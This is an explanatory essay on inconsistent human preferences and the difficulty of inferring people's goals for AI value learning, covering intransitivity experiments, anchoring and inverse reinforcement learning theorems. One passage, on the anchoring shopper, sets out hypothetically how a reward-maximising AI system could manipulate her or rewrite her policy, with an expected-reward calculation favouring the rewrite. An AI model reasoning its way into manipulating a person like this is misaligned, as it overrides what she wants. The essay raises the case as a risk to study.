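The best-known evidence comes from Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*. He used five gambles, each offering a prize or nothing. The prizes fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Participants saw the prizes as numbers but the chances only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and take the bigger prize, but to go by the chance of winning when the gambles were far apart in the series. Someone who does both will choose in a cycle, preferring each gamble to the next one in the series but the last gamble to the first.

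Tversky first screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. One participant chose the gamble with the bigger prize in neighbouring pairs 75%, 85%, 80% and 85% of the time, but chose the gamble with the biggest prize over the one with the smallest only 15% of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by Tversky's test. In an interview afterwards, one participant described the rule almost exactly, but when asked, he said he didn't think it might lead to circular preferences.

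Tversky wanted to know whether reliable cycles could be produced at all, and he said he was not testing whether people's preferences are transitive in general. His results depended on the choice of gambles. Among 36 other students, 13 met his screening criterion with the original gambles, but only 6 did when he increased the differences in the chance of winning.

Regenwetter and colleagues object that Tversky's participants, like Jim's adviser, may have ranked the gambles differently on different occasions. They tested his data against mixtures of rankings, using a statistical method that handles the inequalities correctly. Six of the eight participants had percentages outside the permitted range, but only one was significantly outside it. They then ran a similar experiment with 18 unscreened students at the University of Illinois. Each student chose 20 times between every pair in three sets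 of gambles, one of which used Tversky's prizes adjusted for inflation. Only two of the 54 sets of choices violated the mixture model significantly, both from the same student.

The Illinois data also show why counting cycles is a bad test. Regenwetter and colleagues grouped each student's first choices from every pair, then the second choices, and so on, and counted how many of the resulting 200 triples were circular. One student had 49 circular triples in one set of gambles and fitted a mixture perfectly. The student with the significant violations had only 29 in one of the two sets where those violations occurred. Someone who tosses a coin for every choice will produce about 50 circular triples out of 200, yet those choices are consistent with a mixture in which all rankings are equally likely.

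Failing to reject the mixture model, however, doesn't show that it is true. Regenwetter and colleagues estimate that their test would detect 77% of violations on average, but they drew those violations at random from all possible percentages outside the permitted range. Many were probably far easier to detect than the flat-hunter's.

Later evidence is less favourable to the mixture model. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed Tversky's experiment and four replications, including the one from Illinois. They fitted a two-parameter model in which people weigh the difference in prize against the difference in the chance of winning. Depending on the parameters, it can produce a ranking or a cycle. They also fitted a threshold model closer to the rule Tversky had in mind. They compared the models using Bayes factors, which measure how well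 each model predicts the data, averaged over its possible parameter values.

The choices of 27 of the 116 participants (23%) strongly supported a version of these models that violates the triangle inequalities. The 116 include 26 people whom two of the studies screened out and never fully tested, and 13 who took part because screening suggested they would choose in cycles. In the three studies without such selection, the figure is 20 of 77 (26%). The proportion varies a lot between studies, from 1 of 18 participants in Illinois to 11 of 30 in another replication.

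The methods can give conflicting results for the same person. For the participant who picked the biggest prize over the smallest only 15% of the time, three of the choice proportions add up to 2.15. Regenwetter and colleagues' test gives a p-value of 0.34, so it doesn't reject a mixture, but Ranyard and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor of about ten to one in favour of an unrestricted model over the mixture.

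Ranyard and colleagues also checked whether cycles could be predicted. In four of the studies, they or the original researchers used one set of a person's choices to predict whether the person would violate weak stochastic transitivity in another set. A model with such violations was the best fit for 19 of the 29 people predicted to have them, but for only 4 of the 31 others whose data were available. Pure noise wouldn't produce that difference, but a mixture of rankings might, if people's rankings changed in the same way in both sets of choices.

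Response times can help distinguish the remaining possibilities. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) builds on the well-established findings that people make fewer errors and decide faster when one option is clearly better. If cycles were mostly due to noise, they should therefore include some slow decisions. In one dataset, participants' more frequent choices formed an average of 19.5 out of 95 possible cycles, and in 10.6 of these every decision was fast for that participant. In another dataset, the average was 47.2 out of 306, and every decision was fast in 42.6.

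Their formal test is stricter. They infer that someone prefers A to B only if, for every time limit, she picked A at least as often as B among the decisions she made within that limit. One participant's choices formed a cycle with majorities of 55, 80 and 60 percent, but one of the three preferences failed this test, so the cycle might have been noise. Another participant's cycle had majorities of 65, 90 and 60 percent, and all three preferences passed. The triangle inequalities lead to the same conclusions here, since the first set adds up to 1.95, which is below the limit of 2, and the second to 2.15, which is above it.

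Alós-Ferrer and colleagues claim that no model with transitive preferences can explain a cycle that passes their test, even if the preferences change between occasions. This seems too strong, because the proof assumes that a larger difference in utility always means a faster decision, by the same rule on every occasion. Suppose Jim's adviser took about the same time to decide whichever place she chose. Within any time limit, she would pick A over B, B over C, and C over A twice as often as the reverse. Her choices would then pass the test for a circular preference, although she had a ranking every day. So the test provides evidence against noise, but its evidence against changing goals depends on the assumption about decision times.

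A minority of people probably choose in genuine cycles between gambles like these, though the share is uncertain. Most participants' choices fit a ranking or a mixture of rankings. The gambles were designed to produce cycles, so the results don't show how common cycles are in everyday decisions.

### How far from coherent are choices about money?

When people choose how to spend a budget, researchers can test whether their choices fit a single goal and measure how far they depart from it. Suppose a shopper spends $20 on basket X on Monday, when basket Y would have cost $18. On Tuesday the prices are different, and she spends $20 on Y, when X would have cost $19. She seemed to prefer X on Monday, since she could have bought Y and kept $2, but on Tuesday she seemed to prefer Y.

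Afriat's efficiency index is based on how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove every such contradiction. If the shopper had slightly less than $19 each day, she couldn't have afforded X on Tuesday, so buying Y would no longer show that she preferred it to X. A cut of about 5% is enough, so her index is 0.95. An index of 1 means that no cut is necessary. The economist Sydney Afriat showed that if a finite set of choices contains no contradictions, including those that run through longer chains of baskets, then some utility function fits all the choices.

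Choi, Kariv and colleagues used this index in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), an experiment with 1,182 Dutch adults. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that each had an equal chance. The price of putting money into each account varied from round to round. The average index was about 0.88, so a 12% cut in budgets would typically have removed the contradictions. People who scored one standard deviation higher had, on average, 15 to 19% more household wealth.

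By this measure, many people come fairly close to maximising one utility function, at least within a single session and type of task. But a high score doesn't mean the goal is sensible. Someone who always put everything into the left-hand account would score a perfect 1, even in rounds where the right-hand account paid much more for the same chance.

### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

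People can also have a clear ranking when they choose and a different one when they name a price. Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of $10 and another a 30% chance of $32. Many people choose the safer bet but ask for more money to give up the riskier one. Psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported such preference reversals in 1971. Economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding in 1979, but the reversals persisted with real payments and other controls.

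A reversal looks like a cycle. Suppose a person chooses a safe bet over a risky one, but prices the safe bet at $8 and the risky one at $11. She seems to prefer the safe bet to the risky bet, value the risky bet at $11, and prefer $11 to the safe bet. But her prices may not match what she would choose. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) tested this in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* by also asking people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. Only about a tenth of the reversals came from choices that formed a cycle. Most occurred because people priced the risky bet above sums they would choose over it.

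A researcher who looked only at choices might find one orderly ranking, and a researcher who looked only at prices might find a different one. Each would report that the person's behaviour fits one goal, but an AI system choosing a bet for her would pick a different one depending on which researcher it relied on.

### The description decides what counts as a contradiction

Jim described his adviser's options too coarsely. He recorded them as "library or coffee shop", but she cared about how far she would have to walk. With distance included, her choices follow one unchanging goal, and no mixture is necessary.

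Amartya Sen similarly argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that choices can't be judged consistent or inconsistent without some reference to things outside them, such as a person's aims or values. Suppose a guest leaves the last apple in a bowl, but would have taken one if there had been two. If his options are described only as "an apple" or "nothing", his preference reverses between the two cases. But he may think it rude to take the last apple, and "an apple" and "the last apple" are then different outcomes to him.

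However, if a researcher can redescribe the options freely, any behaviour will fit some goal. The flat-hunter's cycle disappears if "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" count as different outcomes, as they do in Rawat and Rust's log-probability rewards. Adding the time and date to each outcome can also explain why she occasionally departs from her usual pick. If everything she did gets a utility of 1 and everything else gets 0, she has maximised utility at every moment of her life, and the same method makes a rock a utility maximiser for lying where it is.

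Such a function exists for any behaviour, so finding one is no evidence that a person has a goal. It also can't predict what she will do tomorrow, because it doesn't include tomorrow's date. A description that includes where the adviser has been teaching does predict her choice next Monday. Predicting new choices is therefore a reasonable requirement for a finer description, but it isn't enough. "A when the alternative was B" predicts the flat-hunter's future choices as well as anything can, but it doesn't show which flat would be best for her. That also depends on whether the rejected flat matters to her, perhaps because she would regret giving it up, or only affects which features she notices.

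Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, use this problem to criticise attempts to measure whether AI systems have goals. Under one recent proposal, a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that assuming it optimises for that goal predicts its behaviour well. The standard illustration is a mouse that keeps moving towards cheese in a maze. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse's goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese or not to be hungry, and whether it would still want cheese it could only eat later. All these goals may predict the same movements in the original maze. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so that wandering at random reaches it as well as any other behaviour would.

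Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that such a measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system. This goes a bit further than their examples support. A researcher can put a different food in the maze and see whether the mouse still runs, which would rule out some of the goals. But a finite number of tests will always leave several goals that fit equally well, and these may lead to different actions in an untested situation. This makes a single score for "has this goal" unreliable, which is enough for their purposes.

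### Orderly valuations from arbitrary numbers

Even when a description is sensible and the choices pass every test, the resulting goal may depend on an accident. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. They asked whether each student would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of the student's social security number, and then asked for the most the student would pay. For a cordless keyboard, students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

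Each student's own prices were orderly, though. Nearly everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines. In related experiments, Ariely and colleagues asked people how much they would have to be paid to listen to an unpleasant sound. People asked for more money for longer sounds, but those who had first considered a higher payment asked for more throughout.

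The same thing could happen with flats. Suppose a different person, with a clear ranking, says she would pay up to 1,000 for A, 950 for B and 900 for C. If the agent had first mentioned a more expensive flat, she might have said 1,300, 1,250 and 1,200. Both sets of prices give the same ranking and the same differences between flats, and a utility function fits either set. But an AI system negotiating her rent would accept a much higher rent if it had learned from the second set. Repeating the questions might not reveal the problem if she remembers her first answers.

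Replications suggest that the effect is usually smaller than in the original study. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found only very weak effects of arbitrary numbers on what people would pay or accept for ordinary goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated one of the experiments with unpleasant sounds and found a much smaller effect than Ariely and colleagues had. A meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) found a moderate average effect. These results do not justify concluding that people's valuations are mostly arbitrary. The differences between the studies suggest that the influence of an irrelevant number depends on the product and the procedure. To rule out that influence, a researcher has to vary the starting number and see whether the prices change.

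## Separating goals from mistakes

To help someone, an AI system that perfectly predicts her choices must still distinguish those that serve her goals from those that are mistakes, because the choices aren't labelled as either.

The flat-hunter picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time. Perhaps she really ranks the flats A, B, C, and makes a mistake 30% of the time on the first two pairs and 70% of the time between C and A, where the daylight in C distracts her from everything else. Or perhaps she really ranks them B, C, A, and makes a mistake 70% of the time between A and B because she fixates on the rent. Both accounts imply the same three percentages, so both predict her choices as well as possible. But an AI system would rent flat A for her on the first account and flat B on the second.

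Each account combines a goal with an error model, which is an assumption about how a person's choices depart from what would serve that goal.

### Why accuracy can't choose the error model

Christiano's "easy goal inference problem" is to work out what a person wants when her whole policy is already known. He argues that this is still hard. If an AI system only has to do a task as well as an expert, it can copy the expert, and a more accurate model of the expert is always better. But many important uses of AI require better decisions than any available person would make, and even a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets the system imitate her. To improve on her, the system has to discard some of her behaviour and keep the rest, and its model of her errors determines which parts it keeps.

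Machine learning researchers usually choose between models by how well they predict, but this doesn't help when two error models predict equally well. Christiano also doubts that researchers could write down the right one, because he thinks describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be about as hard as describing their behaviour completely. He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people come close to acting rationally, but he is concerned about tasks like designing a city or running a company.

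### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), gave this problem a mathematical form. They describe a person by a reward R, with values between −1 and 1, and a planner p. The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and blunders, and turns the reward into a policy for behaviour, p(R). The researcher knows the person's policy π but not p or R. Any pair for which p(R) = π is compatible with everything the person does or would do.

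Three compatible pairs are easy to construct for anyone.

| Planner | Reward | What an AI maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Exactly what she does already |
| Indifferent: produces her policy whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Anything except what she does |

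The first reward is the trivial utility function from the previous section. The third pair reverses both the reward and the planner, and the two reversals cancel out, as they would for any pair. Suppose we sensibly explain someone's behaviour by saying that she wants health, money and friends, and is slightly bad at getting them. We could predict exactly the same behaviour by saying that she wants illness, poverty and loneliness, and is extremely bad at getting them.

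Mindermann and Armstrong's "no free lunch" theorem generalises this. For every policy and every reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof takes one line, because the indifferent planner produces the person's policy whatever the reward. So even complete knowledge of her behaviour doesn't rule out any reward.

They also use a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show how much harm this ignorance could do. An AI system's regret is the most reward it could have achieved minus the reward it did achieve. Whatever the system does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible in that environment. Suppose R is the reward function for which the best and worst plans are furthest apart, say by 10 units, and the system's plan is 7 units better than the worst and 3 units short of the best. If R is the true reward, the system's regret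 is 3. If the true reward is −R, the order of the plans reverses and its regret is 7. The two regrets add up to 10 for any plan, so one of them must be at least 5.

One reviewer for the conference that accepted the paper found little new in this theorem, given the result by Everitt and colleagues (NIPS, 2018). The reviewer thought the main contribution was the argument that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem.

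### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often face rival theories that fit the same data, and they usually choose the simplest. Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour general relativity over the angel theory, but the angel theory is needlessly complicated. Believing it would also be harmless, because it makes the same predictions. Choosing the wrong goal does matter, because an AI system that maximises it will act differently from one that maximises the right goal, even if both goals explain the person's behaviour equally well.

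Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. A short program can calculate a person's policy from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few lines of code can also turn the policy into any of the three pairs in the table, so these pairs are among the simplest explanations of anyone's behaviour. Reversing a planner and its reward adds only two minus signs, so a goal and its opposite are about equally simple.

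This result depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct planner and reward have the code "0" and every alternative needs a very long program. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which basic operations like reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list take little code. They acknowledge that what makes a language reasonable is an open question. The assumption seems mild to me for ordinary programming languages, but it means the result doesn't hold for every measure of simplicity.

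They also conjecture that a reasonable pair, one that fits human judgements about what is a goal and what is a bias, is more complicated than the three in the table. They argue that such a pair contains a lot of information that isn't in the policy, such as exactly how much an irrelevant number distorts what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine. A reviewer objected that the submitted draft assumed this extra complexity without justifying it, but found their reply convincing. The result about reversed goals doesn't depend on the conjecture, because simplicity couldn't distinguish reasonable pairs from their opposites even if reasonable pairs turned out to be very simple.

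An appendix to the longer version of the paper, first posted in 2017, considers other measures. One counts a program's running time as well as its length. The greedy planner has to run the policy, which works out what the person would do, once for every action it compares, but a slightly longer program can avoid this repetition by recognising this kind of reward and running the policy just once. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated would exclude the three pairs in the table, but would still allow mixtures that use one pair in some situations and another elsewhere.

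### A shopper and an irrelevant number

Suppose a shopper behaves like the students in the experiment by Ariely and colleagues. She will pay up to $56 for a keyboard if she has just thought about a high number, and up to $16 if she has just thought about a low one.

One explanation is that the keyboard is always worth $30 to her and the number distorts her judgement, so her planner adds $26 after a high number and subtracts $14 after a low one. Another is that she judges correctly and the number changes how much she values the keyboard. Both explanations predict every purchase she makes, but they imply opposite ways of helping her.

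| Situation | What she does | If the number distorts her judgement | If the number changes the keyboard's value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| High number, price $40 | Buys it | Talk her out of it | Let her buy it |
| Low number, price $20 | Doesn't buy it | Buy it for her | Don't buy it |

Even if the number distorts her judgement, as most people would say, we still don't know what the keyboard is worth to her. It could be worth $50, with the planner adding $6 after a high number and subtracting $34 after a low one. In that case, an AI system should let her buy it for $40. A researcher could observe what she offers when nobody mentions a number, but would have to assume that she judges correctly then.

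In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong asks why people are so certain that this effect, which psychologists call anchoring, is a bias and not an odd preference. The shopper's choices alone can't be the reason. If she later says that the number misled her, her statement is also behaviour, and someone has to decide whether to trust it over her original choice.

The second explanation also gives an AI system a reason to manipulate her. If a high number really makes the keyboard worth more to her, the system can benefit her by showing her one before she shops. The appendices to the longer version of the paper describe a more extreme case, in which a system can rewrite a person's policy so that she pursues a new goal that is easy to satisfy. Suppose the system is 99% sure that this would override what she really wants, and gives a 1% chance to the theory that she would then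 really want the new goal. Leaving her alone achieves 50 units of reward on either theory. Rewriting her policy achieves 49.8 on the first theory and 100 on the second, which gives an expected reward of about 50.3, so a system that maximises expected reward would rewrite it.

### Can other evidence narrow the options?

People infer each other's goals all the time, and do much better than chance. They can tell that a friend who orders a dish she is allergic to has made a mistake. This is an obvious objection to Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem. They agree that people can do this, but point out that the theorem applies to people too. They conclude that people must share some assumptions about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these normative assumptions, because observation alone can't supply them.

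An AI system could learn to predict these human judgements, which might be enough where nearly everyone agrees. But whoever builds the system has to decide that the judgements are the right standard, and whose to use when people disagree. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known problem about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

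Two people can behave identically for different reasons, so knowing how someone reaches a decision might reveal her goal. The longer version of the paper gives the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want to win money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may have the opposite goal of losing to flatter Bob, and expect to lose because of his confidence. If Alice were a computer program, a researcher could check whether it estimates its chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when that chance is high or low.

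This works only if a variable in the program with a name like "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning. Brains don't have named variables, so a researcher would have to assume which brain activity represents a goal and which represents a belief or a habit. That seems a more modest assumption than a whole error model, and brain data could rule out many explanations that behaviour can't. But knowing the entire mechanism might not be enough. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a simple machine that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses a different button. The switch might override the machine's goal, free it from a constraint or give it a new goal. A commenter replied that the machine has no goals at all, any more than a retractable pen does, and that it makes sense to look for a goal only in something that predicts the consequences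 of its actions and picks the best. I think this is right about the machine, but it doesn't solve the problem of inferring people's goals. Armstrong's example is a chess program that protects its bishops too carefully. It does predict consequences and pick the best, but its goal might be to keep its bishops, or it might be to win, with an inflated estimate of what bishops are worth.

**Evolution.** Knowing what brains evolved to do could help explain people's mistakes. Some biases may be efficient shortcuts for a brain with limited time and energy in our ancestors' environment. Mindermann and Armstrong accept that this knowledge could in theory show which planners are likely, though they expect that to be extremely difficult in practice. But it would identify a person's goals only if those goals roughly matched what brains evolved to do, and Mindermann and Armstrong reject that assumption.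 Christiano similarly thinks that if the brain is optimising anything, the best guess is reproductive success, which isn't what someone designing a helpful AI system is looking for.

If researchers know what people are trying to do in some tasks, they can learn what mistakes people make and use that to infer their goals in other tasks. Shah and colleagues did this in 2019 with simulated agents in small grid worlds. They trained a neural network structured like a planning algorithm to predict an agent's policy from its reward. Given a new policy, they searched for the reward that would make the network produce it.

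Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, trained a network to infer reward directly from behaviour. On the benchmark from Shah and colleagues, it did about as well as possible with every kind of biased agent. In one test with simulated robot arms, the demonstrators reached towards the place where an object should go but never picked the object up. A robot trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the demonstrations made no progress. The method also worked when demonstrators consistently reached for the wrong place, as long as the error was regular enough to reverse.

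This shows that a program can learn an error model, even a very strange one, if it has enough examples labelled with the correct goals. Labelling those goals requires a normative assumption. Schwarzer and colleagues knew their demonstrators' goals because they had programmed them. With people, a researcher might pay participants for each correct answer and assume that they want the money, even though some mainly want to finish early. The method also requires the behaviour to come from the same distribution in training and in use. Someone might make different kinds of mistakes when choosing a flat than when solving a paid puzzle, and a researcher would need to know which flat is best for her to check.

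**Inferring values from other values.** People care about many things that their choices never reveal. Most people have never had to choose whether to have a scorpion in their bedroom, but as de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out, it's easy to guess that they would rather not. He argues that this is possible because many values depend on more basic ones, such as health. If an AI system knows what someone basically cares about and what she believes, it can calculate how much she would value an outcome she has never faced:

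value of an outcome = its intrinsic value + the difference it makes to other things she values.

His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. Suppose she rates catching the flu at −100 and avoiding it at 0, and believes the vaccine reduces her risk from 10% to 4%. Her expected value is then −4 with the vaccine and −10 without it, a difference of 6. If she rates the discomfort of the injection at −1, the net benefit is 5. A system that learned only a utility function might conclude that she enjoys being vaccinated. It couldn't infer that she would also value some other protection from the flu.

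De Font-Reaulx offers this as a way to extend values that a system already knows, and it looks useful for that. It doesn't avoid Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem, because it assumes that people pursue what they value in a roughly rational way. Without that assumption, the system could start from the theory that Miriam wants the flu and is bad at catching it, and extend that theory just as consistently. De Font-Reaulx also doesn't say how to treat false beliefs. Someone may value smoking only because she thinks it hardly affects her health. Smoking has a high value if calculated with her own probabilities and a lower one if calculated with accurate ones, so a system has to decide whether smoking is her goal or a mistake.

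### How much damage a wrong error model does

All these approaches need assumptions about how goals lead to behaviour, and those assumptions will never be exactly right. This might not matter much if small errors in the assumptions led only to small errors in the inferred goal.

Inverse reinforcement learning mostly uses three error models. The optimality model assumes people always choose the best action. Boltzmann rationality assumes they choose each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the total reward they can expect after taking it and β measures how reliably they choose well. (The Bradley–Terry model has the same form for a choice between two options.) Maximal causal entropy assumes people maximise reward plus a bonus for varying their actions.

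*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows which errors in each model's assumptions about behaviour still allow a correct inference, given unlimited data. The optimality model allows no errors, and the Boltzmann model allows the most. With the Boltzmann model, the inferred reward has the same best policies as the person's true reward as long as she is more likely to take the best action than any other, however she distributes her remaining choices. Ranking all policies correctly, including the worse ones, requires every part of the model except the value of β to be right.

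So the Boltzmann model can handle people who are careless in unexpected ways, but it can fail for people who are usually wrong about something. The shopper is usually wrong if the keyboard is worth $30 to her but she usually buys it for $40 after seeing a high number. The flat-hunter is also usually wrong about something, because any ranking of the flats has at least one pair from which she usually chooses the worse flat.

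Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that under all three models, even a tiny error in the discount rate, which sets how much less a person values later rewards, can produce a very different reward. This happens because some changes to a reward don't affect behaviour. Suppose each situation s has a number Φ(s). A person who multiplies rewards by γ for each step of delay will behave the same if every move from s to s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), because the extra amounts cancel out along any path, apart from a fixed amount at the start. But they cancel only for that γ. If Φ(s′) is 1,000 and the researcher uses 0.96 when the true rate is 0.95, an extra 10 units is left over every time the person enters s′, which is far more than her real rewards if those are around 1 unit.

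Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where they are opposites. They prove that any error about the discount rate or about how actions affect the world, however small, can lead to a distance of at least 0.5. They call rewards this far apart nearly orthogonal, meaning almost unrelated, which is a bit strong, since by their formula a distance of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees and unrelated rewards would be at 90. But an AI system that maximised a reward this far from the person's own could still do things the person strongly objects to.

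Small errors in the policy can matter too. Someone who picks flat A over B 50.1% of the time and someone who does so 49.9% of the time behave almost identically, but the Boltzmann model gives them opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that a wide class of error models, including this one, can't guarantee a small error in the inferred reward even when the error in the policy is arbitrarily small.

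These worst-case results show that a method can go badly wrong, but not how often it will. The discount-rate example depends on a reward with large hidden amounts that happen to cancel, and a researcher might reasonably exclude such rewards. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards as one way round the problem, but warn that the true reward must be among those that remain. Deciding which human goals are too strange to consider is another normative assumption.

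More recent work gets better guarantees by assuming more about people's mistakes. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an expert who is slightly wrong about the goal of a task, or who acts more or less randomly than the learner assumes. The error in the inferred reward then stays within limits set by the size of the expert's mistake and the amount of data, and assuming the wrong level of randomness only rescales the reward. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's results, because the paper assumes that the expert behaves exactly as the error model predicts for some reward close to the true one, and they had shown that the Boltzmann model tolerates that kind of error. The guarantees don't cover a person whose mistakes look like the pursuit of a very different goal.

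Other researchers are making error models more realistic. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) replaces the single β with a separate value for each feature of a task. If a person seems to have overlooked a feature in her first demonstrations, the robot gives that feature a low β instead of concluding that she doesn't care about it. The robot then asks for more demonstrations in which she pays attention to it.

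In one version of the flats example, the flat-hunter doesn't notice a difference of 50 in rent. A standard method would infer that 50 doesn't matter to her. A system with a low β for rent would instead treat this as inattention and prompt her to choose again with the rents in mind. If she then chose the cheaper flat every time, that would be evidence that the difference matters to her, which her original choices didn't reveal. But this assumes that she chooses better when reminded of the rent, and a person who cares mostly about daylight might say that the reminder distracted her.

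## Making one coherent goal out of inconsistent preferences

Even if the flat-hunter's choices contain no coherent goal, someone acting for her can construct one from them. Dropping any one of her three preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) breaks the cycle.

| Preference dropped | Resulting ranking | Flat in first place |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A | B |
| B over C | C, A, B | C |
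| C over A | A, B, C | A |

Each repair keeps two of her preferences and reverses the third, which puts a different flat first each time. An AI system that rents her top-ranked flat would therefore rent a different one depending on the repair.

Requiring coherence doesn't determine which repair to make, because all three rankings are coherent. So are the other three possible orders and the seven rankings that include ties. Any of them would protect the flat-hunter from losing money as the stamp-collector did. Avoiding that loss is a reason for her to adopt one of them, but not a reason to adopt A, B, C instead of B, C, A.

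An extra rule could settle the matter, such as contradicting as few of her past choices as possible. If she had picked A over B 80% of the time, B over C 75% and C over A 60%, this rule would discard her preference for C over A and rank A first. If all three figures were 70%, the options would tie. Even when the rule gives an answer, using it means assuming that the preferences she acts on most reliably matter most to her. But she might have wavered between C and A because that was the only comparison in which she weighed rent, noise and daylight together.

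Many economists respond to inconsistent choices by trying to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on without their mistakes, an approach known as preference purification. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, argues that there is often nothing definite to reconstruct. Her example also involves three flats. The small flat has a medium commute and is close to nature, the medium-sized flat has a short commute but is far from nature, and the large flat has a long commute and is a medium distance from nature. Someone who counts advantages will prefer the medium-sized flat to the small one (size and commute), the large flat to the medium-sized one (size and nature), and the small flat to the large one (commute and nature).

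She could escape the cycle by deciding how much each feature matters. But if she has never decided how much extra commuting a larger flat is worth, there is no answer for an economist to discover. Thoma accepts for the sake of argument that people ought to be coherent. Even if a person ought to settle on one ranking, it doesn't follow that one ranking already measures her welfare. Until she settles on one, her own standards may not determine which flat is best for her.

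### Letting people revise their choices

If only the person can resolve the inconsistency in her preferences, a natural approach is to show it to her and ask what she wants to do. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022) with 110 people, mostly Ohio State University undergraduates, who chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30.

Participants first considered six rules that decision theorists often treat as requirements of rational choice, including transitivity. For each rule, they could either let it determine a choice or choose for themselves, and either decision could affect their pay. Someone who adopted transitivity, and then chose A over B and B over C, would get A over C. The researchers also included the opposite of each rule, to check whether participants would adopt any rule they were offered. The opposite of transitivity gives C over A, which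 is the flat-hunter's pattern. Of the participants, 83% adopted transitivity and 11% adopted its opposite, and the figures for the other rules were similar.

Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries like those that had led people to break these rules in earlier experiments. Of those who had adopted transitivity, 43% broke it. Across all six rules, people who had adopted a rule broke it about as often as people who hadn't (30% and 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance). Finally, the researchers showed participants each conflict between their choices and a rule they had adopted. Participants could change their choices, give up the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

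| Response to the conflict | All six rules (468 conflicts) | Transitivity (41 conflicts) | Opposite rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed choices to fit the rule | 47% | 66% | 20% |
| Gave up the rule | 13% | 5% | 35% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 17% | 33% |
| Did both, or stayed inconsistent after a change | 3% | 12% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the changed choices as mistakes that people recognised and corrected. The results for transitivity support this, though they come from only 41 conflicts.

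A follow-up with 500 people online was less encouraging. It tested the independence rule, which requires that someone who prefers one lottery to another should still prefer it when both are mixed with the same third lottery. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, but they changed them to fit its opposite equally often. Some people may change their choices to match whatever rule they have picked. People with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices more often than they gave up the rule (36% versus 17%), while those with above-average scores did each about equally often. This is some evidence against the idea that careful reflection leads people to the rule. But independence is harder to understand than transitivity, and online participants tend to be less attentive, so the follow-up is weaker evidence about cycles.

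One participant said that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and reported switching them all to what the rule would pick. That fits Thoma's account better than the idea of a corrected mistake, because the participant seems to have used the rule to form a preference where there was no settled one before.

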